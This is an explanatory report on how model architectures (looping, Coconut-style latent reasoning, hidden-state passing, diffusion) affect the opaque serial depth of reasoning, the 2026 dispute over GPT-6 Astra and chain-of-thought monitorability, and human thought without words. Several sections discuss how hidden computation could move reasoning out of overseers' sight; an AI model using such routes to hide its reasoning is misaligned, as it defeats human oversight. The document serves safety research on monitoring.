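The limit depends on the model's design, and developers can raise it in several ways. The simplest is to run the same layers more than once before each token, as looped transformers do. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, described several of these models in September 2026. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, processes each token in 22 layers and then sends the hidden states through the same 22 layers again. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model, and it saves memory by storing the weights of only 22 layers. The second pass still takes as much computation as 22 extra layers would, and needs its own entries in the key-value cache.

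Other models loop more, such as Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times, so each token passes through 192 layers. A research model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025 has two opening layers, four layers that repeat, and two closing layers. Whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops. With 64 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 layers. According to Raschka, extra loops stopped helping after about eight on a test of everyday reasoning, but continued to help on mathematics and programming tests.

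Plain looping makes every pass longer but adds no new way to carry information from one token to the next. If looping let the model in the twenty-step example do eight steps per pass, it would write only 142, 121 and 274, but it would still have to write something to get past the eighth step.

A small change to the cache can remove this restriction. Sheffield and colleagues point to a variant in which layers at different depths share their cached keys and values. A later token could then use results from the end of an earlier token's loops at the start of its own, so depth would grow with every token. Developers also have a practical reason to try some kind of sharing, since it saves memory. The Nanbeige team tried sharing the cache between the two rounds but rejected it because the model performed worse.

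### Passing hidden states to the next token

Some designs deliberately carry hidden states from one token to the next. The mildest examples are recurrent layers, which pass a running summary of the text along within the same layer. Each new token lengthens the chain, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for such networks grows with the length of the text. That bound overstates the problem for the recurrent layers now in use. Sheffield and colleagues explain that a computer could calculate the summaries of two common types, Mamba and DeltaNet, for many tokens in parallel, which keeps the true depth only moderately above a transformer's. Kimi-K3, a large open Chinese model, has DeltaNet layers.

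Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues published in 2024, goes much further. The model feeds its final hidden state directly into the next pass in place of a token, and it can repeat this many times before it writes anything. This is latent reasoning, in which hidden states carry the reasoning across steps instead of written tokens. A thousand steps without text therefore give a thousand times the opaque serial depth of a single pass. In the twenty-step example, the model would only have to write the final 274.

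Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written tokens and send hidden states along with them. The model chooses and writes each token as usual. The next pass then starts from a combination of the token and the top-layer hidden state from which the model chose it:

input = (W<sub>H</sub> h) ⊙ σ(W<sub>G</sub> e)

Here h is the hidden state and e is the list of numbers for the new token. W<sub>H</sub> and W<sub>G</sub> are tables of weights learned in training. The function σ converts each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The content therefore comes from the hidden state, while the token determines how much of each entry is kept. The extra calculation adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

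Wang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models in this way. After further training to follow instructions, one of them solved 67.9% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with the hidden path switched on and 64.5% with it off. A standard model trained on the same amount of text solved 62.9%. Before the instruction training, the hidden path also often shortened the model's written reasoning. This effect weakened afterwards, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the worked examples in the training data, which came from ordinary models, taught the model to write everything out again.

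According to Wang and colleagues, their design does not change how the total depth of the computation grows. A standard model that writes T tokens also runs T passes one after another, but each pass has to start from readable text. Their design adds a second path that runs beside the text from the first token to the last, so the opaque serial depth grows with every token. In principle, the model could write an ordinary sentence while the hidden path went from 62 to 142 to 322.

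One of their tests suggests that the trained models made little use of long chains of hidden computation. Each token's hidden state depends on the one before, so recovering the states of a finished solution exactly means going through it token by token. Wang and colleagues instead processed the whole solution at once and repeated this a few times, feeding in the hidden states from the previous round. On four solutions with an average of 420 tokens, three rounds reproduced the cached keys and values to within about 1.2%, and the most probable next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Since a calculation only three passes deep came this close, the models can hardly have relied on hidden chains hundreds of passes long. Larger models with heavy training on hard problems might make more use of such chains.

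Developers can add such a path to a model that is already trained. Cai and colleagues pass a hidden state from a later layer to an earlier layer of the next token. They added this connection to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters and briefly trained it on mathematics. It then solved 39.9% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 35.8% for the same model given the same training without the connection. On a version of the cup puzzle that also required looking things up in the text, a small model with the connection got nearly every sequence of up to 32 shuffles right. A standard four-layer transformer failed to learn the task, even with more than twice as many training steps.

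### Which states count as readable

The opaque serial depth of a design can change greatly depending on what counts as readable to people. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, fills a block with random tokens and then revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. Each round passes on the current tokens and, for every position, a list of numbers reflecting how probable each possible token is.

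Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its depth under both assumptions:

| Model and assumption | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model behind DiffusionGemma | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between rounds | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they cannot | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

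The highest figure is a worst case. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would make the figure about a third as large.

Engels and colleagues then tested which assumption fits better. They limited each list to the eight most probable tokens, or to tokens with a probability of at least 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The more probable tokens were mostly early guesses at the final token in that position or a nearby one. This is good evidence for the lower figure, at least for this model. Engels and colleagues warn that this result depends on how Google designed and trained DiffusionGemma, and that heavy training on right answers alone could make a similar model's states much harder to read.

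Such tests are possible only once a model exists. Sheffield and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a rule that developers could apply before training. An earlier version of their proposal appeared on Redwood's blog in September 2026. The proposal sets three conditions for treating an output inside the computation as readable. The model must first have learned to produce material there that humans can understand, such as text, code or images. Every token it can produce there must have got its meaning from that early training. And its developers must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data, such as an encoding of its own hidden states.

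By this rule, Coconut's hidden states are unreadable, and so are DiffusionGemma's lists, despite the results of Engels and colleagues. The rule also excludes designs that feed back a blend of several possible tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would accept such blends because they still consist of tokens with ordinary meanings.

However, reasoning text that degenerates into gibberish during later training still passes. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can tell in advance whether it will happen. A low score therefore guarantees that long reasoning has to go through tokens that once had ordinary meanings, but not that anyone can follow the text.

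### The dispute over Astra

These distinctions became news in September 2026, days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make less of its "thinking" visible. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping. Developers and outside investigators rely on reasoning text to find out whether a model has done something it should not have, and why. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quoted the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

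Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that several critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. The online essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Greenblatt at length on a more technical concern, that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low for the moment and could easily increase it later.

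Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computational depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its main model of 2023. He added that reading models' reasoning text was becoming less reliable, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

As Raschka explains, a looped model can write out its reasoning like any other, and Astra does. The loops add computation before each token, and the next pass still starts from the text. Some of the alarm came from confusing looping with latent reasoning across tokens. Kahn, for example, writes that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. Raschka also notes that OpenAI had not confirmed the looping, and that Pachocki's figure would fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers.

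If Pachocki's statement is right, Astra cannot be running long chains of hidden reasoning as Coconut does, since even ten hidden steps would normally exceed a factor of two. The statement is less informative about smaller changes. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so nobody outside the company can convert the factor into a specific depth. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, and perhaps somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. They estimate that even a doubling would normally take years. The statement also describes Astra as OpenAI runs it, so it doesn't answer Greenblatt's question about the dial.

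The evidence so far is mildly reassuring about whether other developers will use more loops. The Nanbeige team found that a third loop brought little benefit for the extra computation. The essay on Astra includes a literature survey, compiled by Anthropic's Claude Fable, in which the largest looped model to date has 20 billion parameters and uses only two loops.

The same essay quotes a more basic objection from the researcher Geoffrey Irving. He asked experts in circuit complexity about such arguments, and they told him that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low. He considers a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". His point applies to ordinary models as much as to looped ones, because either may be able to do a great deal of reasoning in a single pass.

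In later OpenAI research, however, Pachocki and fourteen co-authors found that some architectural changes improve what models can do without written reasoning, and so does making the underlying model better at predicting text (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). They expect the reasoning of more intelligent models to become harder to monitor.

### How far only tokens persist

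Levy and colleagues claim that only tokens persist. This is fully true of a standard transformer, which can also send information back to its first layer only through tokens. Plain looping does not change either fact.

When a design feeds hidden states back into the model, the text still determines everything the model computes. A computer can work out a full-bandwidth transformer's hidden states from its tokens by processing them in order, and Coconut's from the question alone. But a long chain of reasoning no longer has to pass through words, and that requirement was the main reason to expect a model's text to contain the important steps.

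Most open models still work in the older way. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open model that reasons in written text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if a closed model had more than twice that. "Only tokens persist" is a good description of how these open models carry reasoning from one pass to the next, though much can happen within a pass. Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their designs, so for those models the description rests on estimates like Sheffield and colleagues' and on statements like Pachocki's.

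## How people keep and process thoughts without words

A standard language model can feed a result back to its first layer only by writing it down, so long chains of reasoning have to be written out. If people needed words in the same way, those who lost their language would also lose much of their ability to reason. Psychologists have tested what people can still do after a stroke or an infection has destroyed most of their language.

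### Calculating with severe aphasia

In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. All three had large lesions in the left half of the brain. One had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills.

The men had severe problems with grammar. In one test they heard sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between two pictures, one of which showed the roles reversed. They scored 49, 32 and 38 out of 100, where guessing would give about 50. They also did no better than chance with written sentences. P.R. could name one of 60 pictures aloud, and the other two men could name none. Two of the men also had trouble with number words. When S.A. heard a number between 20 and 100, he matched it to the right digits 46% of the time, and S.O. could write the correct number word for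 14% of small quantities. Both handled small numbers perfectly when they used digits.

Varley and colleagues therefore set the calculation problems in digits. Some were structured like the sentences the men could not understand. The problems 90 − 60 and 60 − 90 contain the same numbers, and only the order shows which to subtract, much as word order shows who killed whom. Another test had 90 expressions with brackets. In 64 of them, ignoring the brackets and working from left to right would give the wrong answer. For example, 12 − (5 − 2) is 9, but without the brackets it would be 5. The men also had to write a number between 1 and 2, and then larger and larger numbers that were still below 2.

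All three men could still do basic arithmetic and solve problems with brackets. Varley and colleagues concluded that calculation in adults does not depend on the grammar of their language.

This is stronger evidence about grammar than about words. Each man could still match at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right pictures, and all did better than chance at judging whether two words meant the same. They could also use pencil and paper. The person who solves the triangle problem mentally has to remember "thirteen", but these men could write down 13 and look at it later, as a model can with its tokens. The study shows that people can calculate without sentences, but not that they can do long calculations without any symbols to hold the results.

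*Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient* describes another patient, PH, who had lost most of their grammar, including the constructions that English uses to report beliefs ("she thinks that the keys are in the drawer"). PH still did almost perfectly on tasks that require working out what someone wrongly believes. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many such cases. Some people with severe aphasia can reason about causes, solve logic problems, make plans and find their way around.

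These patients are not typical. According to *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*, a high proportion of people with aphasia may have substantial difficulty with numbers. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports that earlier studies consistently found the most severe number problems in people with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding. This could be because calculation usually relies on language, or because a large stroke may well damage both the language areas and nearby areas that support reasoning. A patient who has lost one ability and kept the other is therefore more informative than the correlation, since even one clear case shows that an adult brain can use the second ability without the first.

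### The language network during arithmetic

Researchers can use brain imaging to study the same question in healthy people. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in brain activity. The exact location of the language areas varies from person to person, so researchers first find these areas in each participant. They compare brain activity while the person reads or hears sentences with activity during a similar task without language. The areas that respond more to sentences form the language network. This network responds to the meanings of words and how they combine, whether people are speaking, listening, reading or writing.

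The participants then do other tasks in the scanner. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language network is largely inactive while people do arithmetic, solve problems in formal logic, read computer code or think about what somebody else believes. Arithmetic and logic instead activate what they call the multiple demand network, a set of areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task.

This seems to conflict with older imaging studies, which Varley and colleagues cite, where calculation activated regions associated with language, including Broca's area at the front of the left hemisphere. The apparent conflict probably arises partly because areas with different functions lie side by side there, and averaging over a whole anatomical region can make a neighbouring area's activity look like that of a language area.

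Low activity in the language network does not rule out all inner speech. Fedorenko and colleagues place two speech areas outside the network. One plans speech movements and the other processes speech sounds, and neither is sensitive to meaning. Someone who silently repeats "thirteen" to remember it may be using mainly these areas. The imaging results are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that people calculate in sentences than against the idea that the sounds of words help them remember numbers.

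### Growing up with language

Varley's patients had all learned to talk and calculate long before their injuries. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that people might still need language to learn mathematics, even if they can do without it later. The imaging studies of adults have the same limitation.

Deaf children whose hearing parents know no sign language provide more direct evidence, because they may spend years with little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that such people can still learn mathematics, understand chains of causes and acquire detailed knowledge of the world. Some aspects of their reasoning develop late, and the lack of language harms them in many ways. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from having no words to think with and how much from missing what other children learn by being told.

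In teaching experiments, children and some non-human primates did better at certain problems about relations after learning a word or symbol for a concept such as "same", which suggests that words and other symbols can help with this kind of reasoning. An adult with aphasia may still benefit from having learned such concepts through words decades earlier. Studies of these patients show what adults can do after losing most of their language, but not how much language helped to build the abilities they kept.

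### The case for thinking in words

Several philosophers accept that much thought is wordless but hold that some thought takes place in language. Keith Frankish gives an example, which the Stanford entry retells with small changes. A person deciding whether to go to a party with colleagues silently asks, "What will it be like?" Memories of earlier parties come up automatically and produce a prediction, which the person puts into words as "Henry will probably be there." Henry is annoying, and the person weighs up, without further words, how much effort an evening with him would take. The person then thinks, "I can't face that; I won't go."

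Frankish considers the sentences part of the thinking because each one reduces a large problem to a smaller one that automatic processes can handle. But even in his account, wordless processes find the answers. The person recalls the earlier parties without describing them, and doesn't put into words how those memories led to the prediction about Henry.

Peter Carruthers suggests that the mind has many specialised systems that work partly in isolation, and that language is especially good at combining their results because words combine so freely. An inner sentence can then make the combined result available to all of the systems. Fedorenko and colleagues think the aphasia evidence challenges this proposal, since patients without usable grammar can do tasks that seem to need such combinations. This is evidence against the claim that only language can combine the results, but Carruthers could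 still be right that it often does so in people whose language is intact.

Nikola Kompa defines inner speech as any inner episode that substantially engages the system for producing speech, even if it stops before any sounds are involved and never becomes conscious. In her view, this system is the only source of thoughts with the grammar and meaning of language, so any such thought is inner speech. This conclusion follows largely from her broad definition, under which a person could think in language without experiencing any words.

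The bracket problems pose a problem for this view, because the patients could handle complex structure in arithmetic but not in sentences. A defender could plausibly reply that arithmetic has its own rules, independent of the speech system, but then fewer kinds of thought would need language. Losing only the ability to express sentences formed internally would not explain the three men's results, because they also failed to understand sentences. S.O. could still judge whether written sentences were grammatical, with 35 of 40 right, but he too did no better than chance at working out who did what to whom.

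Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, takes the aphasia research as evidence for a language of thought, an idea that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous. This would be an inner code with its own grammar, separate from any language people speak. The patients' successes are compatible with such a code, but also with thinking that has no language-like structure. If the code exists, people do not hear it as a voice, so it would not make inner speech any more necessary for thinking.

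*Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull's reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, argues that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. It draws on aesthetics and linguistic theory.

Andy Clark's position is easier to reconcile with the evidence from the patients. In *Magic Words* (1998), Clark treats language as a tool that extends what the brain can do, somewhat as pencil and paper do. Putting a thought into words gives it a stable form that people can examine, criticise or come back to later. If this is right, other stable symbols should be able to serve some of the same purposes, as written digits apparently did for Varley's patients. Of the views described here, Clark's also comes closest to the role that reasoning tokens play in a language model, except that a person can go on thinking without language.

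### What lasts from one inner sentence to the next

In Frankish's example, a person deciding about a party may be silent for several seconds between "Henry will probably be there" and "I can't face that". During the pause, the person keeps the goal of deciding and the memories of Henry, and may briefly picture him talking in the kitchen. If the thought of him makes the person tense, the tension continues after the sentence ends.

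Neuroscientists have found activity that could keep a goal or a plan available in this way. In 1989, Shintaro Funahashi and colleagues published recordings from single neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. A light flashed in one of eight places, and the monkey had to wait a few seconds before looking towards that place. Some neurons kept firing faster than usual throughout the wait, but only when the light had appeared in a particular place. Monkeys have no language, so they cannot have remembered the place by silently describing it.

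People can keep some things in mind without such sustained firing. In a 2016 experiment, Nathan Rose and colleagues had people remember two items, such as a face and a word, and told them which one they would need first. Brain recordings showed activity for that item, while activity for the other fell back to its normal level. People could still use the other item later, and a magnetic pulse to the brain briefly made signs of it detectable again. One explanation is that firing leaves short-lived changes at the connections between neurons. For instance, calcium can remain in a neuron's endings for around a second after it fires, so that its next signal has a stronger effect. Researchers disagree about how much of short-term memory depends on continuous firing and how much on these changes, though both could last through a silence.

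Slower changes last much longer. Strengthened connections between neurons can preserve memories of Henry for years, and hormones released under stress may affect alertness for many minutes. The effects of these changes persist from one inner sentence to the next, whether or not the person puts them into words.

A language model's weights also persist from one forward pass to the next. They contain what the model learned in training, but not its progress on the current problem. In a standard model, everything it holds about that problem, including the key-value cache, can be recomputed from the tokens.

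If a developer copies the reasoning tokens to another computer with the same model and the same random seed, the model there will continue just as the original would have. But a friend who reads an exact transcript of the inner speech about the party might like Henry and decide to go, because the transcript doesn't include what made Henry a reason to stay at home.

Losing a sentence also affects people and models differently. If a phone call makes the person forget the sentence about Henry, some reluctance to go may remain. If a developer removes that sentence from the end of a standard model's text and runs the model again on the rest, the sentence can have no further influence. What a person retains is less exact than a token, and people often return from a phone call in the same mood but unable to remember what they were about to decide.

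### One decision at a time

A lot of human thought happens outside inner speech, but people have trouble doing even two very simple tasks at once, so it is too simple to call human thought parallel and a model's reasoning serial. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* gives the example of pressing a key with one finger for a low tone and with another for a high tone. If a second signal that needs its own response arrives at almost the same time, choosing the first response delays choosing the second by several hundred milliseconds. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

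In *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, Sigman and Dehaene (2005) tested which part of a task causes the delay when people do two tasks at once. People had to decide whether a number they saw was larger or smaller than 45, and whether a tone they heard was high or low. Sigman and Dehaene divide each task into perceiving the signal, deciding on a response and making the movement. In their model, perception and movement can overlap with the other task, but the second decision cannot begin until the first has finished.

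In the easiest version of the number task, perception and movement together took about 180 ms and the decision about 550 ms. Suppose a person has to do two tasks with these timings, and both signals arrive at once. The first response comes after 180 + 550 = 730 ms. The person has perceived the second signal by the time the first decision begins, but can't start the second decision until the first is finished, 550 ms later. The second response comes after 730 + 550 = 1,280 ms. It would come after 730 ms if the two tasks could run entirely in parallel, and after 1,460 ms if no part of them could overlap.

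If the second signal arrives later, part of the wait is already over. For a gap of Δ milliseconds between the signals, the time from the second signal to its response is

730 + max(0, 550 − Δ) ms.

With a gap of 300 ms this gives 980 ms, and with a gap of 550 ms or more the delay disappears.

Sigman and Dehaene tested the model by making different parts of the number task harder. When people had to tap twice instead of once, their responses to the number were 175 ms slower, but their responses to a tone that came soon afterwards were not. The extra time went into movement, which can overlap with the next decision. People also responded 91 ms more slowly to numbers close to 45, which are harder to compare with it. Here, their responses to a tone that came soon afterwards slowed too, by about 100 ms, as expected if the extra time goes into the decision.

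They then put the tone first and wrote the number as a word instead of in digits. The word took longer to read, but this made no significant difference to the response time when the number came soon after the tone. People could read the word while they waited for the tone decision to finish. They also had to keep what they had read until then, so the experiment includes a small example of people holding information while they decide about something else.

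Responses to the first task were about 150 ms slower than the model predicted, perhaps because people had to prepare for two tasks. Sigman and Dehaene later found evidence, in *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* (2006), that people also actively organise the tasks, as well as waiting for the first decision to end. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes a wider dispute about whether the brain is unable to make two such decisions at once or whether people make them one after the other as a strategy. In either case, people normally make the decisions about tones and numbers one at a time, and the tasks don't require inner speech.

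### Ten bits per second

The refractory period concerns two choices made within about a second of each other. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, looked for a limit on behaviour as a whole. They asked how many different things a person could have done in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task, and expressed the answer in bits.

An advanced typist produces about 120 words a minute, or two per second. With five characters to a word, that is ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

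2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Slow fingers do not seem to explain this low rate. In one competition, people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded, which largely separates taking in the information from moving. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so each one holds about 65 bits of information. In a recent record, the player studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits per second. Memory champions stay within about a factor of two of ten bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, just under 5 bits per second, and the record for the order of a pack of cards works out at about 18 bits per second.

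Ten bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and some of the figures Zheng and Meister collected are well above it. Speech comes to 39 bits per second and recognising objects to between 30 and 50. They point out that the speech figure doesn't fully allow for the redundancy of language, so the true rate is lower. Even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with what the senses take in. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second. The 6 million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times the typist's output.

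*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) stresses that this number measures only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, so it is not the speed of the brain as a whole. It includes which key a typist presses but not how hard they press it. The typist's brain also has to recognise letters and control muscles, and none of that computation adds to the ten bits. Similarly, a token's theoretical ceiling of 17.2 bits is a poor measure of how much computation the model did to choose it.

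Zheng and Meister consider the objection that the brain absorbs much more without our noticing. They discuss an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual systems. If the kittens saw only orientations within a 40-degree range out of a possible 180, the change amounts to log<sub>2</sub> (180/40), or about 2 bits, however many stripes they looked at. This is a reasonable argument that unconscious learning can store only a little information about the world, but the brain may still do a lot of unconscious processing. Zheng and Meister themselves describe the early stages of vision as massively parallel.

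They do think that people deliberately think through one thing at a time. For example, even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though they would gain a great deal from examining many at once.

### A serial stream on parallel hardware

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett describes the brain as many specialised circuits that work at the same time, with no central place where everything comes together. He compares the orderly stream of thought that people notice to a virtual machine running on these circuits. A virtual machine is software that makes one kind of computer behave like another. Engineers often simulate parallel networks on serial computers, which work step by step. Dennett suggests that the human mind does the reverse and runs a serial machine, rather inefficiently, on a parallel brain.

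Dennett thinks people acquire this machine largely from their culture, and that talking to oneself is an important part of it. He imagines an early human who asks for help when nobody is around, hears his own question and finds that he can answer it. The part of his brain that needed the information had no internal route to the part that had it, and the spoken question provided an external one. Inner speech would later do the same silently. The story is speculative, but it resembles Frankish's example, in which a question in words draws an answer from processes that had not supplied it before.

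The dual-task experiments support the idea of serial steps on parallel hardware, but they give less support to the idea that language makes thought serial, because the bottleneck appears when people choose which key to press. Zheng and Meister discuss a possible origin much older than language. The first nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from danger, and an animal can move in only one direction at a time. If human thinking took over these circuits, it may have inherited their limits. Inner speech would then give order to a process in which people already had to make their main choices one at a time.

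A standard language model also combines parallel work, within each pass, with a serial step, the choice of one token. In people, the best-studied bottleneck occurs when they decide on a response, which is before any words are spoken, and it occurs even if the response involves no words. While making one decision, a person can still perceive and move. Goals, feelings and half-finished plans also persist without being put into words, whereas anything a standard model keeps about the problem has to follow from the tokens.

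The model's bottleneck is also better understood than the human one. A model's developers chose to have it produce one token at a time, and they can change the design. Nobody knows which part of the brain imposes the human limit, or why. A shortage of neurons seems an unlikely cause. Zheng and Meister note that a realistic simulation of simple decision-making needed only 2,000 neurons, and that hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of the brain's outer layer. A fruit fly flies, finds food and courts a mate with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and they estimate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 flies.

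## How far people and models can do without words

People can keep a goal or a half-made plan in mind without putting it into words, so in principle they could go long stretches without inner speech. Psychologists interrupt people at random moments to estimate how often they do go without it.

### Inner speech at random moments

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt designed Descriptive Experience Sampling to keep people's general beliefs about their minds out of their reports. Participants report only on the last second or two before each random beep. Within 24 hours, researchers interview them about each moment and discourage talk of what they usually or always do.

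Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt used this method in the 2008 study that found inner speech in 26% of samples. According to *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, the students heard six beeps a day on three separate days. Heavey and Hurlburt also found mental images in 34% of the samples, feelings in 26%, and what they call unsymbolized thinking in 22%. Unsymbolized thinking is having a definite thought, such as wondering whether a shop is still open, without any words or images that express it. The percentages can overlap because one moment can contain several kinds of experience.

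The share of samples with inner speech ranged from 0 to 75% across the students, but a student with none may still have inner speech at other times. Six beeps a day for three days give at most 18 samples per student. Someone who talks silently 10% of the time has a chance of 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 15%, of not doing so at any of 18 beeps.

A later study by the same group sampled young adults' experiences in an MRI scanner and found inner speech in 29% of samples. When people in the scanner silently judged rhymes on request, activity fell in Heschl's gyrus, which includes the primary auditory cortex, and rose in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which is active when people produce language. Spontaneous inner speech showed a different pattern, so the doubts about studying inner speech by asking people to produce it seem justified.

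Other methods give much higher figures. A review by Ben Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describes an early beeper study in which students filled in a short questionnaire after each signal and reported "interior monologue" in about three quarters of the samples. That study also sampled random moments, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers asked. Hurlburt and two colleagues have argued that people who believe they talk to themselves constantly tend to report inner speech because they expect it, and that they sometimes find hardly any when they examine the sampled moments more closely. Persistent interviewers may also persuade some people that they had no inner speech when it was only faint.

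Questionnaires that ask people to generalise about their lives have a similar problem. Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues found in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* that two such questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high as the beeper and interviews. The usual explanation, which Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report in their smartphone study, is that general estimates reflect what people believe about their inner speech more than how often it occurs. People often overestimate other traits and behaviours too when asked about them in general terms.

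In *Comparing incomparables*, Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024) dispute that conclusion. Brinthaupt helped to create one of the two questionnaires, which asks how often people talk to themselves in particular situations. Someone who talks to themselves every time they lose their keys could give the highest answer to a question about lost keys, even if this takes up two minutes a week. A person can therefore score high on such a questionnaire but report inner speech at few randomly sampled moments. This argument is weaker for the other questionnaire, which simply asks how often people engage in inner speech.

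Whichever figure is right, it is an average over ordinary days, and people will rarely be doing mental arithmetic when the beeper sounds. Judging by the 26% figure, people often do without inner speech, but they may still need it for the tasks in which they use it.

### People who report little inner speech

In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan (2024) tested whether people who report little inner speech perform differently from those who report a lot. They proposed the word "anendophasia" for not experiencing inner speech. They used a questionnaire to choose 46 adults who reported little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot, and gave both groups four tasks.

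Two of the tasks depended on the sounds of words. In one, people had to recall short lists of words in order, including words that sound alike, such as "bought", "caught" and "taut". In the other, they saw two pictures, such as a sock and a clock, and judged whether the names rhymed. The group with little inner speech did worse on both. The difference disappeared among participants who said they had talked aloud to solve the problems, which suggests that talking aloud can substitute for inner speech.

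The groups did not differ on the other two tasks. One required people to switch back and forth between two kinds of problem. In earlier experiments, people switched more slowly while repeating a word aloud, which suggests that they normally remind themselves silently what to do next. Nedergaard has said that some of the people with little inner speech tapped with the index finger for one kind of problem and the middle finger for the other. In the remaining task, people judged whether two pictures were the same. People tend to take longer to notice a difference between two pictures of the same kind of thing, and some psychologists suspect that the shared name slows them down. This delay was about the same in both groups.

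The equal results are limited evidence of equal ability because the groups were small. With groups of 46 and 47 people, a simple comparison of averages has at least an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is about 0.58 standard deviations or larger, so the study could easily have missed a modest disadvantage in switching. For the tasks involving word sounds, it is also unclear which is the cause and which is the effect. Having little inner speech may make rhyming harder, or people who have trouble handling word sounds in their heads may use less inner speech.

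In a 2025 commentary, Andreas Lind argued that these data do not show that some people have no inner voice. The groups differed in how much inner speech they reported, and reporting little is not the same as having none. The selection also relied on a questionnaire, the kind of measure that Hurlburt distrusts. Even someone who never experiences inner speech might use the brain's speech system without noticing, which Nikola Kompa would count as inner speech. The experiment is good evidence that people differ in how easily they can use word sounds in their heads, but whether anyone has no inner speech at all remains open.

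### Models that have to answer at once

With a language model, researchers can prevent written reasoning much more directly, by making the model answer immediately. If the answer is short, the model has only one or a few forward passes to find it.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, tested models this way on easy mathematics problems. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) He expressed the results as a time horizon, a measure that the research organisation METR introduced for longer tasks. The idea is to fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time t that a person would need:

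P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and that the best models' horizon was doubling roughly every nine months.

Greenblatt got the human times by having Opus 4.5, with its reasoning switched on, estimate how long a typical participant in the AIME competition would take on each problem. If every estimate were double the true time, the true horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

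OpenAI's November 2026 study, in which Pachocki and colleagues linked this ability to architecture and better text prediction, measured prediction by the perplexity of the base model, meaning the model before its later training in reasoning and conversation. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub> to the N tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

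(1/p<sub>1</sub> × 1/p<sub>2</sub> × … × 1/p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>1/N</sup>

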